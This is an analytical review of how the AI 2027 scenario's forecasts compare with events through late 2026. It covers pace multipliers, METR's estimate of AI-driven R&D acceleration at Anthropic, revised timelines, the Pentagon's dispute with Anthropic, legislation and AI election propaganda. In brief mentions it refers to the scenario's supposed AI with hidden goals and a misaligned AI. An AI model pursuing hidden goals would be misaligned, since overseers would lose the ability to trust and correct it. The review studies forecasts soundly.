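The team's overall figure in February was about 65%. The team assessed 15 quantitative predictions, seven of them about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. To keep those seven from dominating the result, it averaged the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, which gave figures from 58% to 66%. With all 15 predictions weighted equally, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%.

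As an invented example, suppose seven predictions about computing power each have a multiplier of 1, and the other eight, two in each of four other categories, each have a multiplier of 0.5. The average over predictions is (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5)/15, or about 0.73. The average over the five categories is (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5, or 0.6.

The choice moves the forecast by a year or more. In *AI 2027*, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence runs from January to December 2027, which is 21 to 32 months after publication. Dividing those periods by the multiplier gives new dates:

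| Pace multiplier | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | April 2028 | November 2029 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| 0.84 | May 2027 | June 2028 |

This calculation assumes that reality stays equally far behind the scenario throughout. The team instead expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so it moved its takeoff forecast to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

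Kokotajlo's team graded its own work, but it didn't choose the most flattering average. Self-grading is a bigger problem for the qualitative predictions, most of which the team judged to be on schedule. Verdicts such as "fairly accurate" leave much room for judgment, and a few of the predictions were easy. The AI Futures Project admits, for example, that its description of how companies write rules for their models' behaviour was already true when *AI 2027* came out.

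The team raised its overall figure to about 75% in July 2026 and gave a range of 70–90% in August. It's fair to say that technical progress in 2025 was somewhat slower than in the scenario, but a difference of ten percentage points isn't reliable until an outsider repeats the exercise with a fixed list of predictions.

### The curve behind the original dates

How much a good match with the April 2025 model means depends on how good the model is. One of its two methods projected METR's time horizons forward until they were long enough for a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the work of a top company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. The horizon started at 15 minutes and first doubled in 4.5 months. The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and another 40% to a faster curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less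 time than the one before.

On the faster curve, the time needed for n doublings is:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

This never exceeds 45 months, however large n becomes, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in less than four years, wherever it starts. An outside critic who reviewed the code in mid-2025 made this one of his main objections.

Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder was a horizon of ten years. If that means 20,000 working hours, reaching it from 15 minutes takes about 16 doublings, or 37 months on the faster curve. Lowering the starting point to 15 nanoseconds, an absurdly low figure, raises the number of doublings to about 52 but the time to only 45 months. On the ordinary exponential curve, the same change would add more than 13 years. These figures exclude the further speedup the model includes for AI's help with research.

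The forecasters argued for this kind of curve on the grounds that, for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks, because long projects need few extra skills. The critic doubted that this applies to AI, which has far more examples of short tasks to learn from than of long ones. His objection shows that the shape of the curve largely determined the date, and the model treated the 10% figure as certain. It doesn't show that growth will stay exponential, since a formula that eventually breaks down can still work for a few years.

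Lifland read the critique before publication to check it for factual errors. He agreed to remove one supporting argument and put a range around the 10% figure in his next version, though he still disagreed about method. By August 2026 the team had gone further, listing the dispute over faster-than-exponential growth among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They also wrote that nobody knows what horizon, if any, would be long enough.

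### How the dates moved

During 2025 the authors moved their dates later. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), Kokotajlo attributed his change to better models and slightly slower progress than he had expected. FutureSearch is a forecasting company whose staff had contributed a more cautious estimate to the original timelines forecast. In 2026 everyone moved their dates earlier again.

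| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | 2031 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | |

The first three rows give medians. An automated coder is an AI so good that its maker would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. FutureSearch's dates are for a similar milestone, the superhuman coder. The last row is for a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, which a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

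The revisions were based partly on measurements and partly on impressions. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimated doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. New data from METR supported this change. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A threefold cut removes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, it would bring his date forward by about six months. His median moved by roughly a year and a half in total.

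FutureSearch moved its date by only a year. Its reasons included new AI hacking abilities and several parallels between *AI 2027* and real dealings between AI companies and the US government.

In August the team added methods based on company revenue and on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's best guesses were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the method predicts an automated coder in May 2028.

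The present uplift is very uncertain. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR itself thought was too low. An internal survey at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave an average of 4. With the same doubling time, an uplift of 4 would bring the date forward to autumn 2027, and 1.04 would push it back to spring 2030.

Time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is less reassuring than it seems because all three fed into the same larger model, and the same few people chose the inputs.

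### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

The main cause of the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent about eleven weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewing its researchers. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised by a factor close to 1.3 or 3.

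The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

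Other methods of analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR regarded informal staff polls, in which people claimed to work up to 12 times faster, as very weak evidence.

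The size of the acceleration is easier to establish than how much AI contributed to it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures since 2023, apparently because companies began training models to reason at length. AI systems needn't have done any of the research behind that change in method. METR thought causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025.

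Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

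The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the result shouldn't have surprised anyone. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic had already published an estimate of about 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included unreleased models. But he noted that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

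### A result that the model had nearly ruled out

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted METR's findings into a speed-up of 1.7 due to AI alone. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives nearly the same figure, 1.72. They judged the 1.7 speed-up to be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

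All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

A surprise of this size is evidence against the model as well as evidence for earlier dates. Suppose someone had 80% confidence in the model and 20% in alternatives that gave such a speed-up a 30% chance. If the speed-up is real, her confidence in the model should fall to:

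(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 35%

The speed-up may also be smaller than 1.7. If Anthropic's progress is only 1.3 times its old rate and AI causes 80% of the increase, the speed-up is 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's range.

Kokotajlo's team kept its model but used only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date therefore comes from a model that had just failed a test, and filtering the simulations can't correct a fault in the model's structure. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and acknowledged that the modelling might contain errors.

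### What a moving date tells a planner

In January 2026, Lifland forecast that the automated coder would arrive in early 2032. Ten months later, he expected a harder milestone to be reached in 2027. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, and the Good Judgment Project's best forecasters did it often, but someone setting a budget can't treat either date as settled.

The ranges would have been more useful to a planner than the medians. In August, Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that an automated coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Suppose a ministry needs two years to set up an office that can inspect AI companies. If it had relied on Lifland's January median, it could have waited until 2030 to start. His August range implied a 10% chance that the milestone would arrive within ten months, so even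 an office started then might have opened too late. The ministry can decide whether a 10% chance justifies the cost by considering what the office would prevent, without knowing the year the milestone will arrive.

The August and November forecasts apply only if companies go as fast as they can, or at least don't slow down much on purpose. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. Government planners who might regulate the industry are also partly deciding whether that condition will hold.

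### Early hits and later steps

*AI 2027* predicted that training an AI to write code and browse the web would also make it a good hacker. According to FutureSearch, Anthropic's testers found in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This correct prediction supports the scenario's next claims about hacking, but not its claims about hidden goals or cabinet members who depend on an AI's advice, because those involve other mechanisms.

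Kokotajlo told Asterisk that the developments in *AI 2027* are probably harder to predict than those in his 2021 story. *AI 2027* looks fewer years ahead, but it describes more technological changes, including entirely new AI designs and AI that speeds up its own development. He said his earlier success should raise readers' confidence in him, but only to a limited extent.

METR's finding brings the technical part of the scenario closer, because that part depends on AI's contribution to AI research. But METR's index covers only well-specified tasks, which don't include advising a president. A pace multiplier, such as 65% of the predicted speed, doesn't help predict the Oversight Committee's vote either, because the vote is a choice between options rather than a rate of progress.

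*AI 2027* put its leading company three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but in February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated the real lead among American companies at zero to two months. This early miss isn't counted in the 65%, but it affects the political plot more than a low benchmark score does. If the companies stay that close and a committee that oversees only one of them votes to stop, another American company could reach the same point within weeks.

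## Governments and legislatures: predictions checked against events

*AI 2027* makes about ten institutional predictions for dates up to the end of 2026. Most concern things governments do in private, so they are harder to score than its benchmark predictions. The Pentagon's dealings with AI companies are the main exception, because they produced contracts, official notices and court rulings.

### Claims due by the end of 2026

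The table gives a resolution criterion for each claim in *AI 2027*. Another scorer might word these criteria more strictly or more generously. The table leaves out conditions that already held in April 2025, such as American controls on chip exports to China. A rating of "unclear" doesn't mean that the prediction failed.

| Due | Claim | Resolution criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | The leading company assures the government that its new model will refuse malicious requests | A public or leaked record shows a leading company giving a federal agency this assurance by 31 December 2025 | Unclear |
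| Mid-2026 | China's leader starts to nationalise AI research | By 30 September 2026, the state takes control of leading AI companies or orders them to share their research | Unclear |
| Mid-2026 | China creates a secure AI zone at the Tianwan nuclear plant | By 31 December 2026, satellite images or official documents show a large AI data centre there | Unclear |
| Mid-2026 | Party members discuss blockading or invading Taiwan, and Chinese spies plan to steal model weights | A leak, indictment or official record dates such talks and plans to 2026 or earlier | Unclear |
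| Late 2026 | 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | A major news organisation reports a crowd of that size by 31 December 2026 | Unclear |
| Late 2026 | The Pentagon expands its direct contracts with the leading company for cyber work, data analysis and research | Contracts covering all three grow substantially between October and December 2026 | Partly true |
| Late 2026 | The company doesn't draw attention to the work | The company publishes no prominent statement about it | False |
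| Late 2026 | The contract is an "other transaction", a type free of many procurement rules | An official record describes it that way | True |
| Late 2026 | The contract has a DX rating, which gives it priority over other orders | An official record shows the rating | Unclear |
| Late 2026 | Bureaucracy and procurement rules slow the integration | An audit or Pentagon statement names them as a main cause of delay | Unclear |

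The three claims with firmer verdicts all concern Pentagon contracts, so they can't show how accurate the scenario's political predictions are in general. The claims about China matter far more to the plot. Competing models from Chinese companies in late 2026 wouldn't refute the nationalisation claim, because the merger takes a year in the story.

The Pentagon started more than a year earlier than the scenario predicted, and with more companies. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists an "other transaction" agreement with OpenAI from June 2025, which the Pentagon announced at $200 million. A month later, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. A ceiling doesn't show how much was spent. HigherGov puts the potential value of OpenAI's agreement at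 just under $2 million and shows that the Pentagon extended it by a year, to June 2027. Both facts are compatible with slow integration, but neither establishes a cause.

The type of contract is the only prediction that clearly came true. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland write that they were "not at all confident" about this detail and chose it to be concrete. The Pentagon often uses such agreements for prototypes, so the base rate would have been as good a guide as the scenario. A simple count of correct predictions would give this detail the same weight as the predicted nationalisation of China's AI industry.

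How accurate the contracting prediction looks also depends on which edition a scorer reads. In the PDF of *AI 2027*, the Pentagon "quietly begins contracting" the leading company in late 2026, which is more than a year too late. In the current website version, the Pentagon quietly but significantly begins to scale up such contracts, which fits the earlier awards much better. Authors may have good reasons to correct a text, but scorers need a dated copy of the original to judge it fairly.

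### Claims due in 2027

Most of the scenario's political claims aren't due yet. In its April 2026 review, FutureSearch found early counterparts for some of them.

| Due in 2027 | Claim | Counterpart in FutureSearch's review |
|---|---|---|
| January | The leading company withholds its best model from the public, and only a few dozen officials know what it can do | Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations |
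| February | The President rejects nationalisation, and China steals the model's weights | None |
| May | Staff need security clearances, and the company sidelines or fires some who care about AI safety | The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| July | Rival companies ask for regulation to slow the leader, but too late | None |
| August | The White House plans to use the Defense Production Act to give rivals' data centres to the leader | The Pentagon threatened to use the same law against Anthropic |
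| October | A leak leads to subpoenas, foreign demands for a pause and an Oversight Committee | None |

Part of the January claim has come true early. Anthropic withheld a powerful model from the public, but it announced the model and published a detailed evaluation of its hacking abilities, whereas in the scenario the public doesn't know what the model can do.

The August prediction and the real event matched to it involve the same law but have little else in common. In the scenario, officials secretly plan to use the law to seize computing power from rival companies. According to FutureSearch, the Pentagon actually threatened to use it to make one company remove restrictions on its model.

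FutureSearch also saw little of China's predicted role and counted this as evidence against China playing a major part, though it allowed that China's activities might simply be unknown. In April 2026, however, the scenario's main Chinese events weren't yet due. Spying is also meant to stay hidden. Suppose a reader gives a 50% chance that China is planning a theft, and thinks the public would have heard about such a plan by then with a probability of 5%. Hearing nothing should lower her estimate only to:

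(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49%

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The closest parallel in the review began with a contract dispute. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies with links to foreign adversaries. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude.

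OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of the same week (Fortune, 2026). FutureSearch writes that OpenAI accepted the terms Anthropic had refused. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* complicates that claim by describing a limit that the department understands to prohibit deliberate surveillance of Americans. The agreement covers classified systems, so it supports the scenario's general expectation that the Pentagon and a leading AI company would work more closely together.

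The formal determination followed on 3 March, under two separate laws. Anthropic challenged them in two courts, with opposite results.

| | Title 10 designation | FASCSA designation |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Whose actions can create a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
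| Was it a response to Anthropic's public statements? | Yes, it was unlawful retaliation | No, it followed from a refused contract term |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the Pentagon | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

The appeals court's ruling under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) and the California judge's ruling can both stand, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The appeals court distinguished the California judge's reasoning without rejecting it, because FASCSA defines a supply-chain risk more broadly. The dissenting judge thought that FASCSA also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

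The case hasn't ended. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings favouring the executive. Three reversals don't give a base rate without the number of similar rulings the court left in place, and federal appeals courts rarely rehear cases as a full court.

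In April 2026, a judge was protecting an AI company from the Pentagon. In October, the company was excluded from Pentagon contracts with a higher court's approval. Neither date is the right one for judging the scenario, which is another reason to put a deadline in the resolution criterion.

### Was the parallel a hit?

FutureSearch compared Anthropic's exclusion with the scenario's prediction that in May 2027 OpenBrain's staff will need security clearances and the company will sideline or fire some of them. Whether the prediction counts as correct depends on how many of its details a scorer requires to match.

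| Version of the claim | Did the designation make it true? |
|---|---|
| Officials treat limits on the use of AI as a security risk | Yes |
| Officials punish people or companies for supporting AI safety | Two courts disagree |
| Security rules push safety-minded staff out of a leading AI company | No, because the Pentagon excluded a whole company |
| This happens in May 2027, through a two-month deadline for clearances and a fear of whistleblowers | No, and it isn't due yet |

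The first version came true, but it leaves out almost everything that made the prediction distinctive. The second is closer to FutureSearch's reading that the government had presented safety commitments as disloyalty. The California judge's finding supports that reading, but the appeals court's majority contradicts it.

A scorer who hadn't seen the news would probably have written something like the third version. The passage describes people losing their jobs or influence inside a company that stays close to the government, so she would have looked for dismissals and refused clearances. She probably wouldn't have counted the government cutting off a supplier. By her criterion, the claim is still open, since it could come true in 2027.

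FutureSearch's wording also makes some parallels look closer than they are. Several of its quotations from the scenario are paraphrases. In its summary, the government threatens to use the Defense Production Act, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, but in the scenario the White House only draws up a contingency plan. The review also places the Pentagon contracts in early 2026, although the scenario has them in late 2026. These changes are small and probably innocent, but anyone who already knows what happened is likely to err toward a match.

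The scenario could also have matched either outcome of the dispute. FutureSearch counts Anthropic's $200 million contract as a parallel to the Pentagon's growing use of AI companies in the scenario, and the company's exclusion as a parallel to the scenario's sidelined staff. If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms, the result would have resembled OpenBrain's close relationship with the government.

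A long scenario has many chances to match events by coincidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a scenario makes 40 claims about governments and a year brings 50 notable news stories about governments and AI. That gives 2,000 possible pairs of a claim and a story. If one pair in 500 looks alike by chance, a reader would expect to find about four parallels by chance alone. A handful of parallels is therefore weak evidence that the scenario is reliable.

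In its account of its agreement, OpenAI mentions a planned Pentagon working group with leaders of AI companies and cloud providers. The group is a poor match even for an early version of the story's Oversight Committee, because it is a forum for discussion, whereas the committee helps to manage a company.

A blind test would give a better answer. One person would write resolution criteria from the April 2025 text alone. Another would remove the names and dates from a list of real events and mix in an equal number of plausible invented ones. Scorers who didn't know which events were real would then look for matches to the criteria. If they found as many matches among the invented events as among the real ones, the matches would not be evidence of the scenario's accuracy.

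FutureSearch acknowledges that it can't measure how many details the story got right or how close they were, yet it raised its probability that later parts would happen. The increase is reasonable for further disputes over military use of AI, but not for a Chinese theft or a misaligned AI.

### How often do bills become law?

AI 2027 describes no new statute in any country before its two endings split in October 2027. In a footnote about early 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland say Congress and the courts can't stop OpenBrain because these institutions are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed.

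Base rates support the prediction about Congress, since only about 2% of bills in recent Congresses have become law. A forecaster estimating an AI bill's chances should therefore start near 2%, then adjust for its sponsors, its support in both parties and whether it has passed a committee.

Congress is much more likely to pass some AI law than any particular AI bill. If members introduce 150 AI bills and each independently has a 2% chance, the chance that at least one becomes law is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. The true figure is lower because many bills overlap or depend on the same political conditions. Whether a forecast counts as correct also depends on its wording. The Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, would be a hit for "Congress passes a law about AI" but a miss for "Congress regulates the development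 of powerful AI".

Counting bills can also mislead because Congress often puts unrelated measures into one large bill. In 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in a budget bill. The budget bill was much more likely to pass than an ordinary bill, but the ban also had to stay in it. If a forecaster gave the bill an 80% chance of passing and the ban a 40% chance of staying in it, her forecast for the ban becoming law would be 32%. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, and the bill became law without it.

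### Statutes, postponements and voluntary promises

The Senate vote was a setback for federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law. Kokotajlo and Lifland's footnote lists pre-empting state legislation among the favours that the White House could do for an AI company in 2027. In December 2025, after the vote, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An order can start lawsuits, but it can't cancel a state's law by itself. The administration was therefore trying to pre-empt state laws earlier than the footnote's date, but it did not succeed in 2025.

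State legislatures play almost no part in the scenario, although they passed some of the most relevant laws. In September 2025 California's governor signed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. He had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier. New York's governor signed a law on similar subjects in December 2025. A forecaster who expected states to legislate as slowly as Congress would have missed both laws.

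The European Union's AI Act shows that a date set in law can still change. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its main duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to apply from August 2026. In early 2025 a forecaster could reasonably have given this a high probability, since the law had already passed and the date would hold unless the EU changed it. The EU then postponed the duties. Forecasts should give separate probabilities for a law being passed, entering into force and being enforced.

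Voluntary promises have come more quickly. Seven American AI companies agreed to a set of safety commitments at the White House in July 2023, and leading companies signed another voluntary accord there in September 2026. This fits the expectation that governments ask companies for promises before they impose duties. But that expectation also implies that binding rules will follow, which the 2026 accord doesn't show because it is voluntary too.

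Courts mattered more than Kokotajlo and Lifland's footnote suggests. When FutureSearch published its review in April 2026, about a month after Hegseth's formal decision, a federal judge had already blocked one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic. That is fast compared with any legislature. The footnote was more accurate about deference. According to Steptoe, the appeals court resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because the case concerned national security. However, both rulings were about limits on the government, and neither tested whether a court could stop an AI company from building a dangerous system.

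### General expectations and details

Three general expectations have held up reasonably well: that governments' security agencies would become more involved with AI, that most laws would come slowly, and that companies would make voluntary promises. None is strong evidence for *AI 2027* in particular, because someone who expected AI to progress slowly could have predicted all three in April 2025.

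The scenario's more distinctive predictions were less accurate. The Pentagon signed contracts with four companies in the summer of 2025, whereas in the scenario it draws close to one leading company in late 2026. The Pentagon's most public dispute was with a company that refused its terms, whereas the scenario's leading company, OpenBrain, is careful to maintain good relations with the executive branch. Judges and state governors made important decisions that the President and his advisers make in the scenario.

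Knowing the general trend would have been of limited use to a defence contractor. In 2025 it could have correctly predicted that the Pentagon would care more about AI and still have built its products on Claude. It needed to know that the Pentagon would set a deadline of 30 September 2026 for ending all its Anthropic-related activities, but neither the scenario nor general expectations included anything like that.

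## Elections, propaganda and persuasion: predictions checked against evidence

Propaganda leaves more public evidence than a government's private decisions do. Researchers can count advertisements, track accounts and run experiments on voters, so they have measured more about propaganda and persuasion than about any other institutional change the scenarios describe.

### An internet split into four

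In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo's 2021 story, Russia and other states use language models to produce far more propaganda by 2024, at lower cost. American campaigns train models on polling results to learn which content pushes readers towards an opinion. Platforms use AI to remove more posts, and chatbots nudge their users towards approved views. By 2026 the internet has divided into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Most people stay in one and adopt its opinions. The same environment shapes Western politicians, and their governments become gridlocked as a result.

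In the story, cost is one cause of the split. Models that censor and persuade are expensive to build, so small organisations rent them from a company like Google and accept its politics. A "Christian Coalition" builds its own email, social network and payment system, but its AI is years behind.

Some of the broader claims came true. Russia, China and Iran use tools such as ChatGPT and Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns, according to *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026). The story also predicted a patchwork of laws against AI propaganda. About 30 American states now have laws on deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of real people) in campaign ads, though not all require a disclaimer, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (NHPR, 2026). Personalised persuasion may arrive later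 than predicted. The Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser told NHPR that he expects AI ads in the next election cycle to target individuals based on their online behaviour.

The four territories in the scenario never appeared. The large American platforms moved moderation in the opposite direction from the one it described. The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) reports that Meta and X replaced professional fact-checking with notes written by users.

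Kokotajlo has backed away from the prediction. After ChatGPT came out, he added a note saying he was a bit less concerned about AI propaganda, though he wasn't sure why. In 2026 he told Asterisk that he had "basically missed this". He used to say that governments, companies and campaigns had been slower to misuse the technology than he feared, but he now doubts that explanation. He also thinks he extrapolated a political trend that reversed. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to be moderating in the left's favour, and he expected the right to leave and build its own internet. Then Elon Musk bought Twitter, moderation became less fashionable, and several companies moved closer to Donald Trump.

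He still has "huge error bars" on how much AI propaganda there is and what it does. He can't tell whether it is as influential as he wrote or close to negligible, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. Collier added that the platforms probably have data too, but Twitter isn't sharing it. This uncertainty applies to propaganda's effect on opinion. The prediction about territories still fails, because everyone would have noticed if most people had moved to one of four separate internets.

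### The warnings of 2024

Many people outside AI forecasting had similar fears. Experts surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Dozens of countries were due to hold national elections that year.

Studies published afterwards found much less harm than the warnings had suggested. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI for the Knight First Amendment Institute in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). Half weren't meant to deceive, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta said AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. The Alan Turing Institute, in *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the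 US election result, but attributed this mainly to a lack of data on how such content affects voters.

All three studies had gaps in coverage. The 78 cases were only those that journalists had noticed, and Meta's figure leaves out anything its fact-checkers never saw. The studies also describe the tools of 2024, so they are weak evidence about later elections.

Online propaganda can also disrupt an election when no one knows how many votes it changed. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign in favour of the leading candidate. The court acted without a measurement of the campaign's effect on voters. AI's role in the campaign is unclear.

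### The American midterms of November 2026

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, counted AI-generated ads throughout the campaign. Its first report, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), came out in May, and its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) updated the count in September. The October figures below come from The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026), and the final figures come from CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*.

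| Date of count | AI ads found | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | At least $19.7 million |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| October | 220 | Over $137 million |
| Last weekend before the election | Close to 300 | Over $187 million |

*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) notes that the final figure is more than 3,000 times the spending in the 2024 cycle. But the 2024 figure was only about $50,000, so almost any real use of AI would have produced a very large multiple. As of May, AI ads made up only about 1% of the nearly $2 billion that congressional and gubernatorial campaigns had spent on advertising.

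The counts are probably too low, because the researchers relied on news reports about AI ads, disclaimers, and images that were visibly artificial or showed people doing things they hadn't done. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study that found no disclosure on more than 70% of AI campaign videos. Undisclosed ads that look real are the easiest to miss and may also be the most likely to fool viewers.

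More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, but the Democrats won in a landslide. In Michigan, the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed won his Senate race despite a fake video of him laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". James Talarico won in Texas after his opponent's campaign released a video of him defacing a Bible with a crayon. The strategists who spoke to NHPR concluded the ads hadn't mattered much, partly because so many were absurd.

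That conclusion rests on opinion. A loss doesn't show that an ad failed, because the ad may still have gained the candidate votes. Ken Paxton won the Republican primary in Texas after an AI ad showed his rival dancing with a Democrat, but we can't tell from his victory whether the ad helped. Expert opinion also seems to have followed the results, since strategists and other experts told The Straits Times before the election that such ads appeared to be effective.

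Foreign campaigns seem to have had small audiences. CNA reports that American intelligence agencies found that attempts by Russia, Iran and others appeared minimal overall and did not surge around election day. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from their own circles.

Cyabra, a company that sells social media monitoring, examined about 274,000 posts on six races across four platforms. UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* article, reports that about one post in nine showed signs of coming from a fake or coordinated account. Yet real users accounted for 99.8% of views on X. If that means views of posts by real users, and if one in nine also holds for X alone, the average fake post got about one-sixtieth as many views as the average real one:

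(0.2 / 99.8) × 8 ≈ 0.016

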